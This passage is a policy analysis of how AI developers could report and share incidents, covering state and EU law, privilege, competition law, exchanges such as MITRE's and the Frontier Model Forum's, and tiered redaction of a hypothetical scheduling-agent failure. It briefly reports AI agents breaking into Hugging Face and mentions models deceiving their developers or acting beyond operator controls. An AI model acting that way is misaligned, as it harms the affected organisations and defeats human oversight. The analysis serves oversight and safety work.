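The states also give officials fairly broad discretion to share reports with other parts of government. California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before sharing, while New York allows but does not require them to do so. In New York, a report stays exempt after the office passes it to another government body, but that rule would not bind a federal agency, which answers requests under federal law.

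California's emergency office must restrict reports about the internal use of models to those of its own staff with a specific need to know, but the statute sets no such restriction for reports about models that customers use.

Company A would get none of this protection, because its misdirected appointment notices are not a critical safety incident in any of the three states. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records law when companies submit them under the act. If Company A volunteered its report, it would have to rely on the general exceptions in that law, such as those for trade secrets. The states give special protection only to reports of the rarest and gravest events, but a learning system would depend mostly on reports of smaller failures and near misses.

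California's first annual summary is not due until 2027, and an incident that a developer reports to Illinois in January 2027 may not appear in an official summary until January 2029. Each state requires its agency to send the summary to the governor and legislators, and to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois summary as public, though the act does not require the agency to publish it.

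Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and source code, keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it. They may still issue warnings, and they may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable agreement. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a graded arrangement under which sensitive information goes to smaller audiences on confidential terms.

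Article 78 lets authorities request only "strictly necessary" data from a company, but those words don't limit what authorities may release. A 2025 article on the Oxford Law Blogs misreads them as a limit on disclosure when it argues that Article 78 favours companies. Its other argument, that companies can block access merely by asserting confidentiality, is more plausible, because Article 78 doesn't tell officials how to check whether something a company calls a trade secret really is one.

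Article 78 would not keep Company A's own copy of the report out of court, or stop the authority that received the report from using it in an enforcement case. The article protects the company's secrets, but one of its stated aims is also to protect the regulator's inspections, investigations and audits.

### How California and the EU treated the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI.

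That answer is understandable given the wording of SB 53. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack killed and injured nobody. The closest category covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to bring out such deception and requires the behaviour to demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the standard.

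The attack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, but California still sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, although its duty to do so was open to dispute. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which makes it harder for them to argue that such breaches need not be reported. The office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

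The EU received a report and California did not require one, but neither system passed the lesson on to other developers. GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. It adds that the public heard of the recent incidents from researchers, the companies involved and government testers. Other developers know about the Hugging Face case largely from documents that OpenAI chose to publish and an outside investigation that it allowed.

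### What federal law offers in the United States

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws require disclosure in some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and federal law adds duties in healthcare and finance.

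In Company A's case, the health-privacy rules would probably require the hospital to tell the 212 patients about the breach, normally within 60 days of discovering it, so the patients would hear of it even if the company shared nothing.

The federal government's newest guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for highly capable AI. Three of the guidance's ten practices are about reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The ten practices cover near misses as well as incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's controls.

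The practices are voluntary, and guidance of this kind cannot make a document privileged or give a company immunity. Neither can the White House task force's October demand that developers disclose such incidents immediately. H.R. 9333, which would begin with voluntary reporting, could change the law, but companies cannot rely on anything in the bill until Congress passes it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists sharing incident information as a subject for future work.

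A company that follows the guidance or the task force's demand therefore has only the ordinary protections for business information that the government holds. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. A company would be wise to get that assurance in writing before it sends a report. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. Neither law creates a privilege in court or limits how a regulator may use the report.

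The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes much further, and it is the nearest thing in American law to a complete package. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a method of attack or a security vulnerability, and measures to defend against them. A company must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The act then provides several protections:

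- Federal and state agencies may not release the information under public-records laws.
- Governments may not use it to regulate the sharer's lawful activities.
- Nobody may sue a private company for sharing or receiving it in the way the act prescribes.
- Private companies that exchange it for cybersecurity purposes do not break federal competition law by doing so.
- A company that gives it to the federal government does not lose any privilege it already had.

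Even this would leave Company A exposed to lawsuits from patients, because the act protects it from lawsuits over the sharing, and the patients would be suing over the wrong messages. The act also probably doesn't cover the memory fault, which is a malfunction rather than a threat from an attacker. The alert threshold might count as a vulnerability, because someone could use it to avoid detection, so the company might be able to share that one field under the act.

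The act is also hard to rely on because Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November, and early in 2026 extended it to 30 September 2026. It will cover a new exchange in December 2026 only if Congress renews it again, so a platform should confirm the renewal before telling its members that they have this protection. Information that companies shared while the act was in force stays protected after a lapse.

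### When an exchange becomes a competition problem

The eight developers on Company A's platform compete with one another. Competition law restricts what competitors may tell each other because they could use the information to coordinate their prices, output or customers instead of competing. American courts usually weigh an exchange's benefits against its effect on competition. The risk is greater when there are few companies, when the information is recent and when readers can tell whose it is. EU law is especially strict about exchanges of future prices or production plans.

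Technical safety information seldom raises this problem. In a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to break competition law, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning fits Company A's account of how its agent's memory mixed up patients' contact details, although the statement did not cover AI malfunctions.

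Other parts of the report need more care. If it named the hospital, seven rivals would learn which client might be ready to change supplier, or could use the information to agree not to compete for one another's clients. Giving a release date for the repaired version would reveal a business plan.

Even a safety statistic can be commercially sensitive. If Company A reports ten incidents and a rate of one per million tasks, its competitors can work out that its agent performed ten million tasks. The careful comparisons that McGregor wants depend on this kind of figure. A neutral receiving body could collect the number of tasks from each developer and keep it from the others.

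Members can also create legal risk by how they respond to a report. Each developer may decide on its own to postpone its product after reading about the memory fault. But if all eight agree to postpone, they have jointly restricted what customers can buy, and a good safety reason may not be a complete defence. An exchange can reduce this risk by having a lawyer review the agenda and by leaving every decision about products and prices to the individual companies.

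Membership rules can cause a different problem. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, because its rules let members make it harder for their competitors to join. An AI exchange that required each member to contribute a report would have a better justification, since the rule prevents free riding. But if the exchange became important for building a safe product, a new rival that was willing to contribute would have a serious complaint if members kept it out.

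### The hospital model of privilege

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gave American hospitals a fuller solution to the lawsuit problem. A hospital can send safety information to a patient safety organisation, a body listed by the federal health department that collects and analyses reports from many providers. The act calls this material "patient safety work product", which includes analyses the hospital prepares for the organisation and reports to it, as well as the organisation's own analyses.

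This material is privileged, so neither side in a lawsuit can demand it or use it in evidence, with narrow exceptions such as certain evidence of a crime. It is also exempt from public-records requests, and the people who hold it must keep it confidential.

The privilege does not cover a patient's medical record, billing information or any other original record. It also does not cover information that exists separately from the safety system, and sending a copy to the safety organisation does not make the original privileged. If a nurse gives the wrong dose, the patient can obtain the chart that records the dose but usually not the hospital's later analysis of why the nurse made the mistake.

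Company A sells software and does not provide healthcare, so it could not use this act. The hospital could report the incident to its own patient safety organisation, but that would not protect the developer's report to seven competitors. If Congress passed a similar law for AI developers, the division would work roughly as follows.

| Part of Company A's file | Original record or later analysis | What the patients' lawyers could obtain |
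|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Original record | The log, with limits to protect other patients |
| Engineer's memo of 12 January | Original record | The memo |
| System prompt and alert threshold | Original records | Both, though a judge could restrict who sees them |
| 212 people affected and 19 days to detection | Facts that the log shows | Both figures, by working them out from the log |
| Finding that memory mixed up contact details | Later analysis | Not the written finding, but their own expert could reach it |
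| Why no alarm sounded and what the company should have done sooner | Later analysis | Neither part of the written account |

The court could still obtain the memo, probably the most damaging document, just as it could if the company had shared nothing. The law would remove much of the extra risk created by writing the report, but not the risk from having harmed the patients.

That distinction matters for the eight-company exchange, where fear of lawsuits raised the cost of sharing from 3 to 9 while each member gained at most 7. If privilege removed 5 of those 6 extra points, sharing would cost 4, and each company would have a net gain of 3 if all eight joined. Sharing would be worthwhile with as few as six members. The remaining point represents lawsuits that privilege cannot prevent, such as one by a patient who first learns of the incident from a leaked report.

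In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that reports of harmful incidents did not become privileged when a hospital put them in its patient safety system, because state law already required the hospital to keep them. An AI law with the same limit would not protect mandatory notices from disclosure in litigation. Company A would then need to keep its short notice to an authority separate from its longer explanation for other developers.

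### Safe harbours and the people they could hurt

A safe harbour protects an organisation from some penalties or liability if it reports an incident in the way a law sets out. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Aviation regulators have long waived certain penalties for people who report promptly. The argument is that a regulator loses little by waiving a fine for an event it would not otherwise have known about, and it learns of the danger in time to prevent the next case.

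How much waiving the penalty would encourage companies depends on the penalty's size. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Even for the smallest of these developers, that is less than 0.2% of revenue. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Waiving the penalty would therefore be a much stronger incentive in Europe. It would probably persuade few companies in California, because lawsuits there could cost them far more than the fine.

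The objection is that secrecy and leniency protect companies but harm victims and the public. Patients who cannot see Company A's analysis must pay an expert to repeat it. Suppose the 212 claims are worth $500 each, or $106,000 in total, and the expert charges $80,000. Even with a strong case, the patients might find no lawyer willing to take it. Privilege would then have protected the company from paying for the harm, even though every original record remained available.

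If reports are exempt from records requests, nobody outside government can check whether officials read them, acted on them or ignored several warnings about the same product. An anonymised total published a year later would not reveal that. Under the state exemptions, journalists also could not have learned which developer had the problem, though people choosing a hospital or a scheduling system have a fair interest in knowing.

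GovAI's other recommendations partly answer this objection. It recommends combining the safe harbour with independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers make repairs. These conditions would require a company to give up some control over the investigation in exchange for leniency, so the public would not have to rely only on trusting the company.

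A safe harbour is hardest to design for companies that ignored a warning. If it covers them, Company A could escape a penalty despite its engineer's memo. If it excludes them, Company A has little reason to come forward, and the exchange loses the kind of report it is already least likely to receive. A narrower waiver could avoid some of this difficulty by forgiving a late or incomplete report while still letting the regulator punish the harm and the failure to act in January. Company A would, however, gain less from reporting than it would under a full safe harbour.

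Protecting the analysis while leaving the facts open is the more promising compromise for lawsuits, but it has two weaknesses that matter especially for AI. The first is that the original records may not exist. Hospitals keep medical records because they need them for treatment and the law requires them, but a developer might delete an agent's logs after a month, or overwrite its memory while repairing the agent. The patients would then have a right to facts that nobody could recover, while the only full account sat in a privileged report.

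In Europe, signatories of the Code must keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The reporting sections of the three state laws contain no comparable rule on logs, so a law creating an American privilege would need to include one.

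The other weakness is that a company can choose where its employees record their concerns. If Company A told its engineers to send every concern through a privileged safety channel, the memo of 12 January would never become an ordinary record, and the company could hide what it knew. To prevent this, a law could protect only analysis that begins after an incident and that the company submits to the exchange. Warnings from before the harm would remain unprotected, however the company labelled them.

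With those limits, and a duty to give each patient a plain account of what happened, Company A could explain its memory fault to the other developers without giving the patients' lawyers a complete analysis to use against it. The patients would still have the memo, the log and their right to sue, but they would have to pay for some of the analysis themselves. That cost is the strongest remaining argument against the compromise, though a court could reduce the cost by appointing one independent expert and making the company pay.

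## Deciding who may see which parts of a report

Even if Congress passed such a privilege and Company A was willing to send in its report, the company would still want to know who would read it and how much they would pass on. The other seven developers can test their own agents without knowing which hospital was involved, and someone choosing a hospital doesn't need an activity log. A platform can therefore use tiered access, which gives different readers different amounts of detail from the same report.

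### Choosing the receiving body

The receiving body takes in the reports, stores them and decides what to release. Four kinds of organisation could do the job.

| Receiving body | Trust | Expertise | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Low among companies, which it can fine; higher among the public | Strong on the law, uneven on engineering | Can demand records and penalise companies |
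| Security agency, such as CISA | Depends on whether it passes reports to regulators | Strong on attacks, weaker on malfunctions | Can warn whole industries, but usually can't order a repair |
| Industry association, such as the Frontier Model Forum | High among members, low among outsiders | Strong, because members' own engineers take part | Can at most expel a member |
| Independent non-profit, such as MITRE | Potentially high on both sides, if its funders don't control it | Depends on whom it can afford to hire | Only what members grant it by contract |

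In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, set up a programme for confidential safety reports. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to another organisation, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting and analysing the reports. NASA had the expertise and no power to punish pilots. It also couldn't order an airline to change anything, so it had to pass warnings back to the regulator.

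A security agency seems a reasonable compromise, though companies that rely on one are exposed to changes in government policy and legal terms. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), the agency checks, anonymises and adds context to what companies share before deciding how to respond. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026) described a plan for the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for security flaws. CISA, which until then had the central role in warning about such flaws, would only help. The government also recently replaced a council in which infrastructure companies discussed threats, and the new charter omits the old one's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

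An industry association avoids these problems, but its members decide what everyone else learns. A non-profit is better placed to serve both companies and the public, though it needs a steady income. The non-profit MITRE runs the main public list of software vulnerabilities for CISA, and in April 2025 its contract came within a day of expiring before the agency extended it.

An independent non-profit seems the best choice for Company A's platform, provided that the membership contract makes up for the non-profit's lack of legal power. The contract could oblige members to preserve logs, answer questions and accept expulsion if they misuse a report. The non-profit would also need a written rule on when it would alert an authority in an emergency, so that members know in advance. Company A would still send any notice the law requires directly to the regulator.

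### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what they could share and under what legal protections. It had also tried a simpler kind of sharing, briefing researchers at the other companies on jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat reports.

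All six members take part in the pilot. Anything they share must fall into one of three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functions.
- *Threats*, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who the attackers might be and how they might attack.
- *Capabilities of concern*, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously.

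The agreement also limits what a company may do with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats and building up intelligence about attackers
- developing models more safely, for example by generating training data that closes a known safety gap
- preparing responses to incidents
- testing models for safety and security
- strengthening safeguards against known methods of attack
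- safety research
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
- monitoring systems for odd behaviour, intrusion and misuse
- finding and repairing weaknesses in the company's own systems

When recipients need to read a report, limiting how they use it can address fears that they will exploit it commercially. For example, Company B's engineers have to read about a flaw to check for it, but Company B can promise not to use the report in a sales pitch. Such promises are hard to police. If a company trains its model on data that closes a safety gap and the product also becomes more reliable for customers, nobody can easily separate the permitted benefit from the commercial one.

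The Forum describes its legal and technical arrangements only in outline. They are meant to keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. In its three published accounts of the exchange, the Forum doesn't explain who inside each company may read the material, whether anyone removes the contributor's name, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, making it impossible to investigate whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

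In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the exchange to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity.

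In February the Forum wrote that sharing had "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety. By May it was making the stronger claim that sharing had "led to" concrete improvements. No figures support either claim. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had earlier described details of the exchange's implementation and use as "unclear". The Forum could clear up some of this without exposing secrets by publishing how many items members shared, how long a warning took to reach other members, or how many shared jailbreaks stopped working on a second company's model.

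The Frontier Model Forum keeps its exchange separate from legal reporting. In slides presented at NIST's May workshop, it said that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting, and its brief advises against designing exchanges in which taking part triggers a duty to report. This should reassure companies that fear a voluntary report will be treated as an admission, but it also leaves authorities dependent on what companies tell them directly.

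### MITRE's incident portal

MITRE opened its AI Incident Sharing site in September 2024. The site takes a wider range of reports than the Forum because it invites reports of accidents as well as attacks, and anyone can submit one (MITRE, 2024). Company A could report its memory fault without being a member of any group.

When an organisation submits an incident, MITRE considers admitting it to a group of trusted recipients, who get protected and anonymised data about other incidents. MITRE promised only to consider the organisation, although IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) described this as an exchange of information for membership. The discretion is useful because automatic admission would let an attacker join by inventing an incident, but it also means that a company can contribute and receive nothing in return.

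Liaghati and Baker (2024), who led MITRE's work on AI threats and the research centre behind the project, described in slides how reports would be shared. A company would submit a report under a data-sharing agreement, MITRE would store it in a protected database, and the trusted group could then receive an anonymised version. They also showed a dashboard of trends, marked as a concept, and asked companies to test the submission system.

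The format builds on STIX 2.1, a standard that security teams use to exchange information about threats in a form that software can read. A STIX "bundle" is a package of separate, linked objects. In *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) say they wanted to capture the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. STIX suits tiered access because a sender can attach a different handling label to each object, so Company A could release the cause and withhold the alert threshold. It suits malfunctions less well because it was developed around attackers, and Company A's incident had none.

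MITRE made few of the form's fields required. Liaghati told IT Brew that this was deliberate, to make sharing easier. But analysts can't compare detection times across incidents if half the senders leave that field blank.

*Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) described the project's plans to speed up incident sharing and spread anonymised information about both attacks and failures. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported the results of that phase. Most of them concerned ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which gained more than 20 case studies and over 45 attack techniques and moved to monthly updates. The team also helped produce a first "rapid response" report on an emerging incident.

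Their summary doesn't mention the portal, and MITRE's announcements from 2024 to 2026 don't include the number of reports received or passed on. Few companies may have contributed, or MITRE may prefer not to publish the number. A company deciding whether to join therefore can't tell how much information it would get in return.

### Colour labels for passing information on

Once a member has a report, it needs to know whom it may tell. Security teams indicate this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. The current version has four colours, one of which has a stricter variant.

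| Label | Who may have the information | What Company B could do with Company A's lesson |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | The engineer who heard it in a meeting couldn't tell a colleague |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Test and repair its own agent |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | Also warn the hospitals it serves |
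| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Also tell developers outside the platform |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

Under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, Company B could repair its agent but couldn't explain to its hospitals why they should install the update quickly. TLP:AMBER allows sharing with clients, but FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, so a hospital that only bought a scheduling agent might not count. An AI platform should write its own definition of "client".

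The protocol's weakness is that it relies on recipients to follow it. A label doesn't encrypt the file or record who opened it. Violating a label may carry no penalty beyond lost trust unless the recipient has also signed a contract. FIRST states that the labels aren't meant to affect public-records laws, so a journalist could still request a report marked red from a government agency.

In August 2016 the FBI sent an amber alert about attacks on state election systems, and Yahoo News reported its contents eleven days later. Leaks can also be accidental. To get a summary, an engineer at Company B might paste an amber report into an AI assistant that belongs to another of the eight developers.

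The labels also can't specify how recipients may use a report. Company B could obey TLP:AMBER and still use the report to plan a sales campaign. A platform should combine the colours with a list of permitted uses like the Forum's, and put both in the membership contract.

### The government centre that has not opened

Many security specialists want a dedicated channel. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked areas of AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

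The US government promised such a channel, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Companies in a single sector, such as water or finance, use existing ISACs to warn one another. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the new centre would be the first without a sector of its own. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office.

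The centre doesn't appear to exist yet. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA called it "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He knew of no launch date, and officials were still considering how to divide leadership between government and industry. The government hadn't announced the centre's opening by early December and has published no terms, so a company can't find out who could join, who would see its name, or whether a regulator could read the reports.

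A private group has meanwhile taken the same name. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) advertised the group's launch in October 2025. A company should therefore check which AI-ISAC it is dealing with before sending anything.

Some in the industry would rather use existing hubs than create a new centre. IT-ISAC, the IT sector's own hub, argued for this in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It has an interest in the outcome, though members of existing hubs do already trust one another. These hubs would be a poor fit for Company A's fault, because a healthcare hub would warn hospitals but not a bank whose agent had the same kind of memory.

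In the meantime, the government has built Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury. It collects reports of software flaws that people find with AI tools and helps get the flaws repaired, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. It was already receiving reports when the White House presented it in the summer of 2026. A report about a misbehaving scheduling agent would be outside its purpose.

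In October the president announced an AI task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible part in it. On 12 November the task force discussed how infrastructure operators might report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted no rule (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*). The same article reported that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress extended in September, will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again.

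The plan closest to Company A's platform is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which more than 120 technology organisations proposed in August (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Members would report security incidents and near misses in confidence and tell affected organisations promptly. No single vendor could control the findings, which matters because the chipmaker NVIDIA leads the group. The draft refers to security incidents, so it is unclear whether a plain malfunction would qualify. In August the backers were still inviting others to help write the rules.

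### Company A's report in four versions

The eight developers have no ready-made scheme to join, so they would have to set their own tiers of access. Suppose they choose a non-profit to receive the reports. It appoints vetted investigators, such as university researchers and independent testers, who don't work for a competitor and who sign a confidentiality agreement for each case. The twelve fields in Company A's report could then be shared as follows.

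| Field | Receiving body | Vetted investigators | Member companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 March 2026 | 2 March 2026 | First half of 2026 | 2026 |
| Developer | Company A | Company A | Withheld | Withheld |
| Client | The hospital's name | "A regional hospital" | Withheld | Withheld |
| Sector | Healthcare | Healthcare | Withheld | Withheld |
| Model version | Scheduler 4.2 | Scheduler 4.2 | An agent with lasting memory that sends email | An agent with lasting memory |
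| Activity log | Whole log, with codes in place of patients' details | The same log, on the receiving body's computers | A short reconstruction with invented people | Withheld |
| System prompt | Stays with Company A, which must preserve it | Read at Company A if the case requires it | Withheld | Withheld |
| Alert threshold | 25 messages a day | 25 messages a day | Set at more than twice the daily number of errors | Withheld |
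| Cause | Full analysis | Full analysis | Memory carried contact details from one person's record into another's, with a test for the fault | The agent mixed up people's contact details |
| People affected | 212 | 212 | 100 to 500 | 100 to 500 |
| Days to detection | 19 | 19 | Two to four weeks | Under a month |
| Earlier warning | Memo of 12 January, without the engineer's name | The same | Staff had raised the fault beforehand | Withheld |

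The receiving body needs the names, the exact date and the version to check that the report is genuine, to notice if the same product fails again and to reach Company A in an emergency. Investigators need the developer's name and the version to question the right engineers, and can ask for the hospital's name if they need its records. The other developers can test their own agents without any of these details.

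Naming the sector in the public version could help members identify the developer, since they read that version too. If only two of the eight developers serve hospitals, the word "healthcare" would narrow the possibilities to those two. But if the sector is left out, a hospital reading the public version won't learn that the agent worked in a hospital. The receiving body could partly make up for this by publishing yearly totals by sector.

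Company A should directly warn the forty hospitals that run the same version of the product, so that they don't have to depend on any of the four versions of the report. It knows which hospitals they are, and its warning should name the product and explain how to limit the damage until the repair arrives.

**Log and system prompt.** The log is the most useful item for reconstructing the failure and the most dangerous to store. The hospital would have to agree to its release, even if codes replaced the names, because the log contains data about patients. Investigators would read it on the receiving body's computers but could not copy it. The system prompt can stay where it is, since nothing suggests that it caused this fault and a central store of eight companies' prompts would attract thieves. Members would get a reconstruction of a few steps, enough to show how an address saved during one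 task appeared in another.

The cause and the remark about the alert threshold should be shared at different times. Members need the cause at once because their own agents may be making the same mistake. They could check simply by giving an agent tasks for two invented people and seeing whether the second person's message goes to the first person's address. The remark about the alert threshold can wait six weeks, until all forty hospitals have the repair. Developers can learn from it to watch for errors that stay below a daily limit, without learning that the limit was 25.

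The public could read the one-line cause after about 90 days. A delay makes sense because other companies' products may share the fault. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days before publishing a flaw.

A range of 100 to 500 people shows how serious the event was almost as well as the exact figure of 212, and it is harder to match with a news story. Giving the time to detection as a range has the same advantages.

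The engineer's warning is the hardest field to assign to an audience. Members can learn from it, because a company that ignores its own staff has a management problem as well as a software problem. The public has at least as good a claim to know, but this fact would harm Company A most if someone identified the company. It is also the first field the company would omit from its reports if it expected publication, so the table leaves it out of the public version. The patients can still seek the memo through the courts.

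### How tiers fail

Microsoft gives selected security firms advance details of flaws in its software so they can protect customers quickly. In March 2012, attack code appeared online that seemed to contain information Microsoft had given those firms. Two months later, Microsoft expelled one of the firms, Hangzhou DPTech of China, from the programme for breaking its confidentiality agreement, but the attack code was already public.

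The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that can read a report. If each has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 13% with seven organisations and 64% with fifty. A platform that expects to grow should therefore limit the members' version to information that Company A could tolerate becoming public.

A company that picks its own label loses nothing by choosing red, the strictest one, but this prevents other developers from learning from the incident. If most reports are red, engineers who need the information to do their jobs will start to ignore the label. The platform could make amber the default, ask for a written reason for anything stricter, and give each restriction an end date. For example, the label on the alert threshold would expire once the last hospital had installed the repair.

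The receiving body should be able to challenge a label. Letting it overrule the company would be riskier, because members who saw that happen even once would send less detailed reports afterwards. A workable compromise might let the company keep the label but require the receiving body to publish how often each member asks for a red label.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of frontier models. That first step would still leave out a ten-person firm that builds a booking agent on another company's model. Such a firm could have the same memory fault as Company A and no security team to find it. Large developers may be absent too. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with industry partners.

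The platform could relax the contribution rule for those with nothing to submit by sending small firms urgent warnings without asking for a report in return, and by admitting researchers as investigators. Both steps increase the number of readers and therefore the risk of a leak. The extra risk is small for a one-sentence warning that names nobody, but it isn't small for the activity log, so there is good reason to admit researchers one case at a time.

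Preparing four versions of a report can delay the warning to other organisations. Someone has to replace patients' details in the log, Company A's lawyers have to approve the wording, and the receiving body has to check that readers can't identify the company by combining the versions. If this took six weeks and Company B's agent was making the same mistake at the same rate, about eleven messages a day, it would send some 470 more messages to the wrong people before the warning arrived.

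The platform should therefore send a short alert before the versions are ready. Within two days, it could advise members to check whether their agents' memory carries contact details from one person's record into another's. The alert would not name any company or mention any alarm, and the fuller account could follow once it is finished.

Someone also has to read the alert sooner than Services Australia read OpenAI's e-mail. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information fails to reach the people who need it when nobody is responsible for receiving it. Each member should have to name an on-call engineer who can receive an alert at any hour and has the authority to switch the agent off.

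## Removing identities from individual reports

The on-call engineer who reads the alert will probably wonder whose agent failed. There are only seven other developers it could be, and an engineer in the same business knows their products, so deleting Company A's name may not be enough to hide its identity. Working out the name from the remaining details, or from outside information, is called re-identification. De-identification means removing or blurring the details that make re-identification possible.

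### Confidential and anonymous reports

A platform has to decide who may know the sender of a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists three options. In an open system, anyone can see the sender's name. A confidential system hides it from everyone except the receiving body, and an anonymous system hides it from the receiving body too.

The choice between confidential and anonymous reporting matters most when a report is unclear. Company A might write that its agent's memory mixed up contact details without explaining whether this happened when the agent saved an address or looked one up. Other developers would need to know which, so that they could check the right part of their own software. An analyst can phone Company A and ask if the report is confidential, but usually has nobody to phone if it is anonymous. Some newspapers use SecureDrop,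 which gives each anonymous source a code name for logging in again and answering questions, but this works only if the source comes back.

Anonymous reports are also hard to check. A competitor could invent a fault, or two people could describe the same event, and the receiving body might not notice. But anonymity protects the sender without relying on anyone to keep a promise, since a body that never knew the name can't leak it or give it to a court. That could be valuable to an engineer whose employer wants to keep an incident quiet. It helps Company A less, because a receiving body with eight members could often guess which one sent a report.

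### How NASA handles a pilot's report

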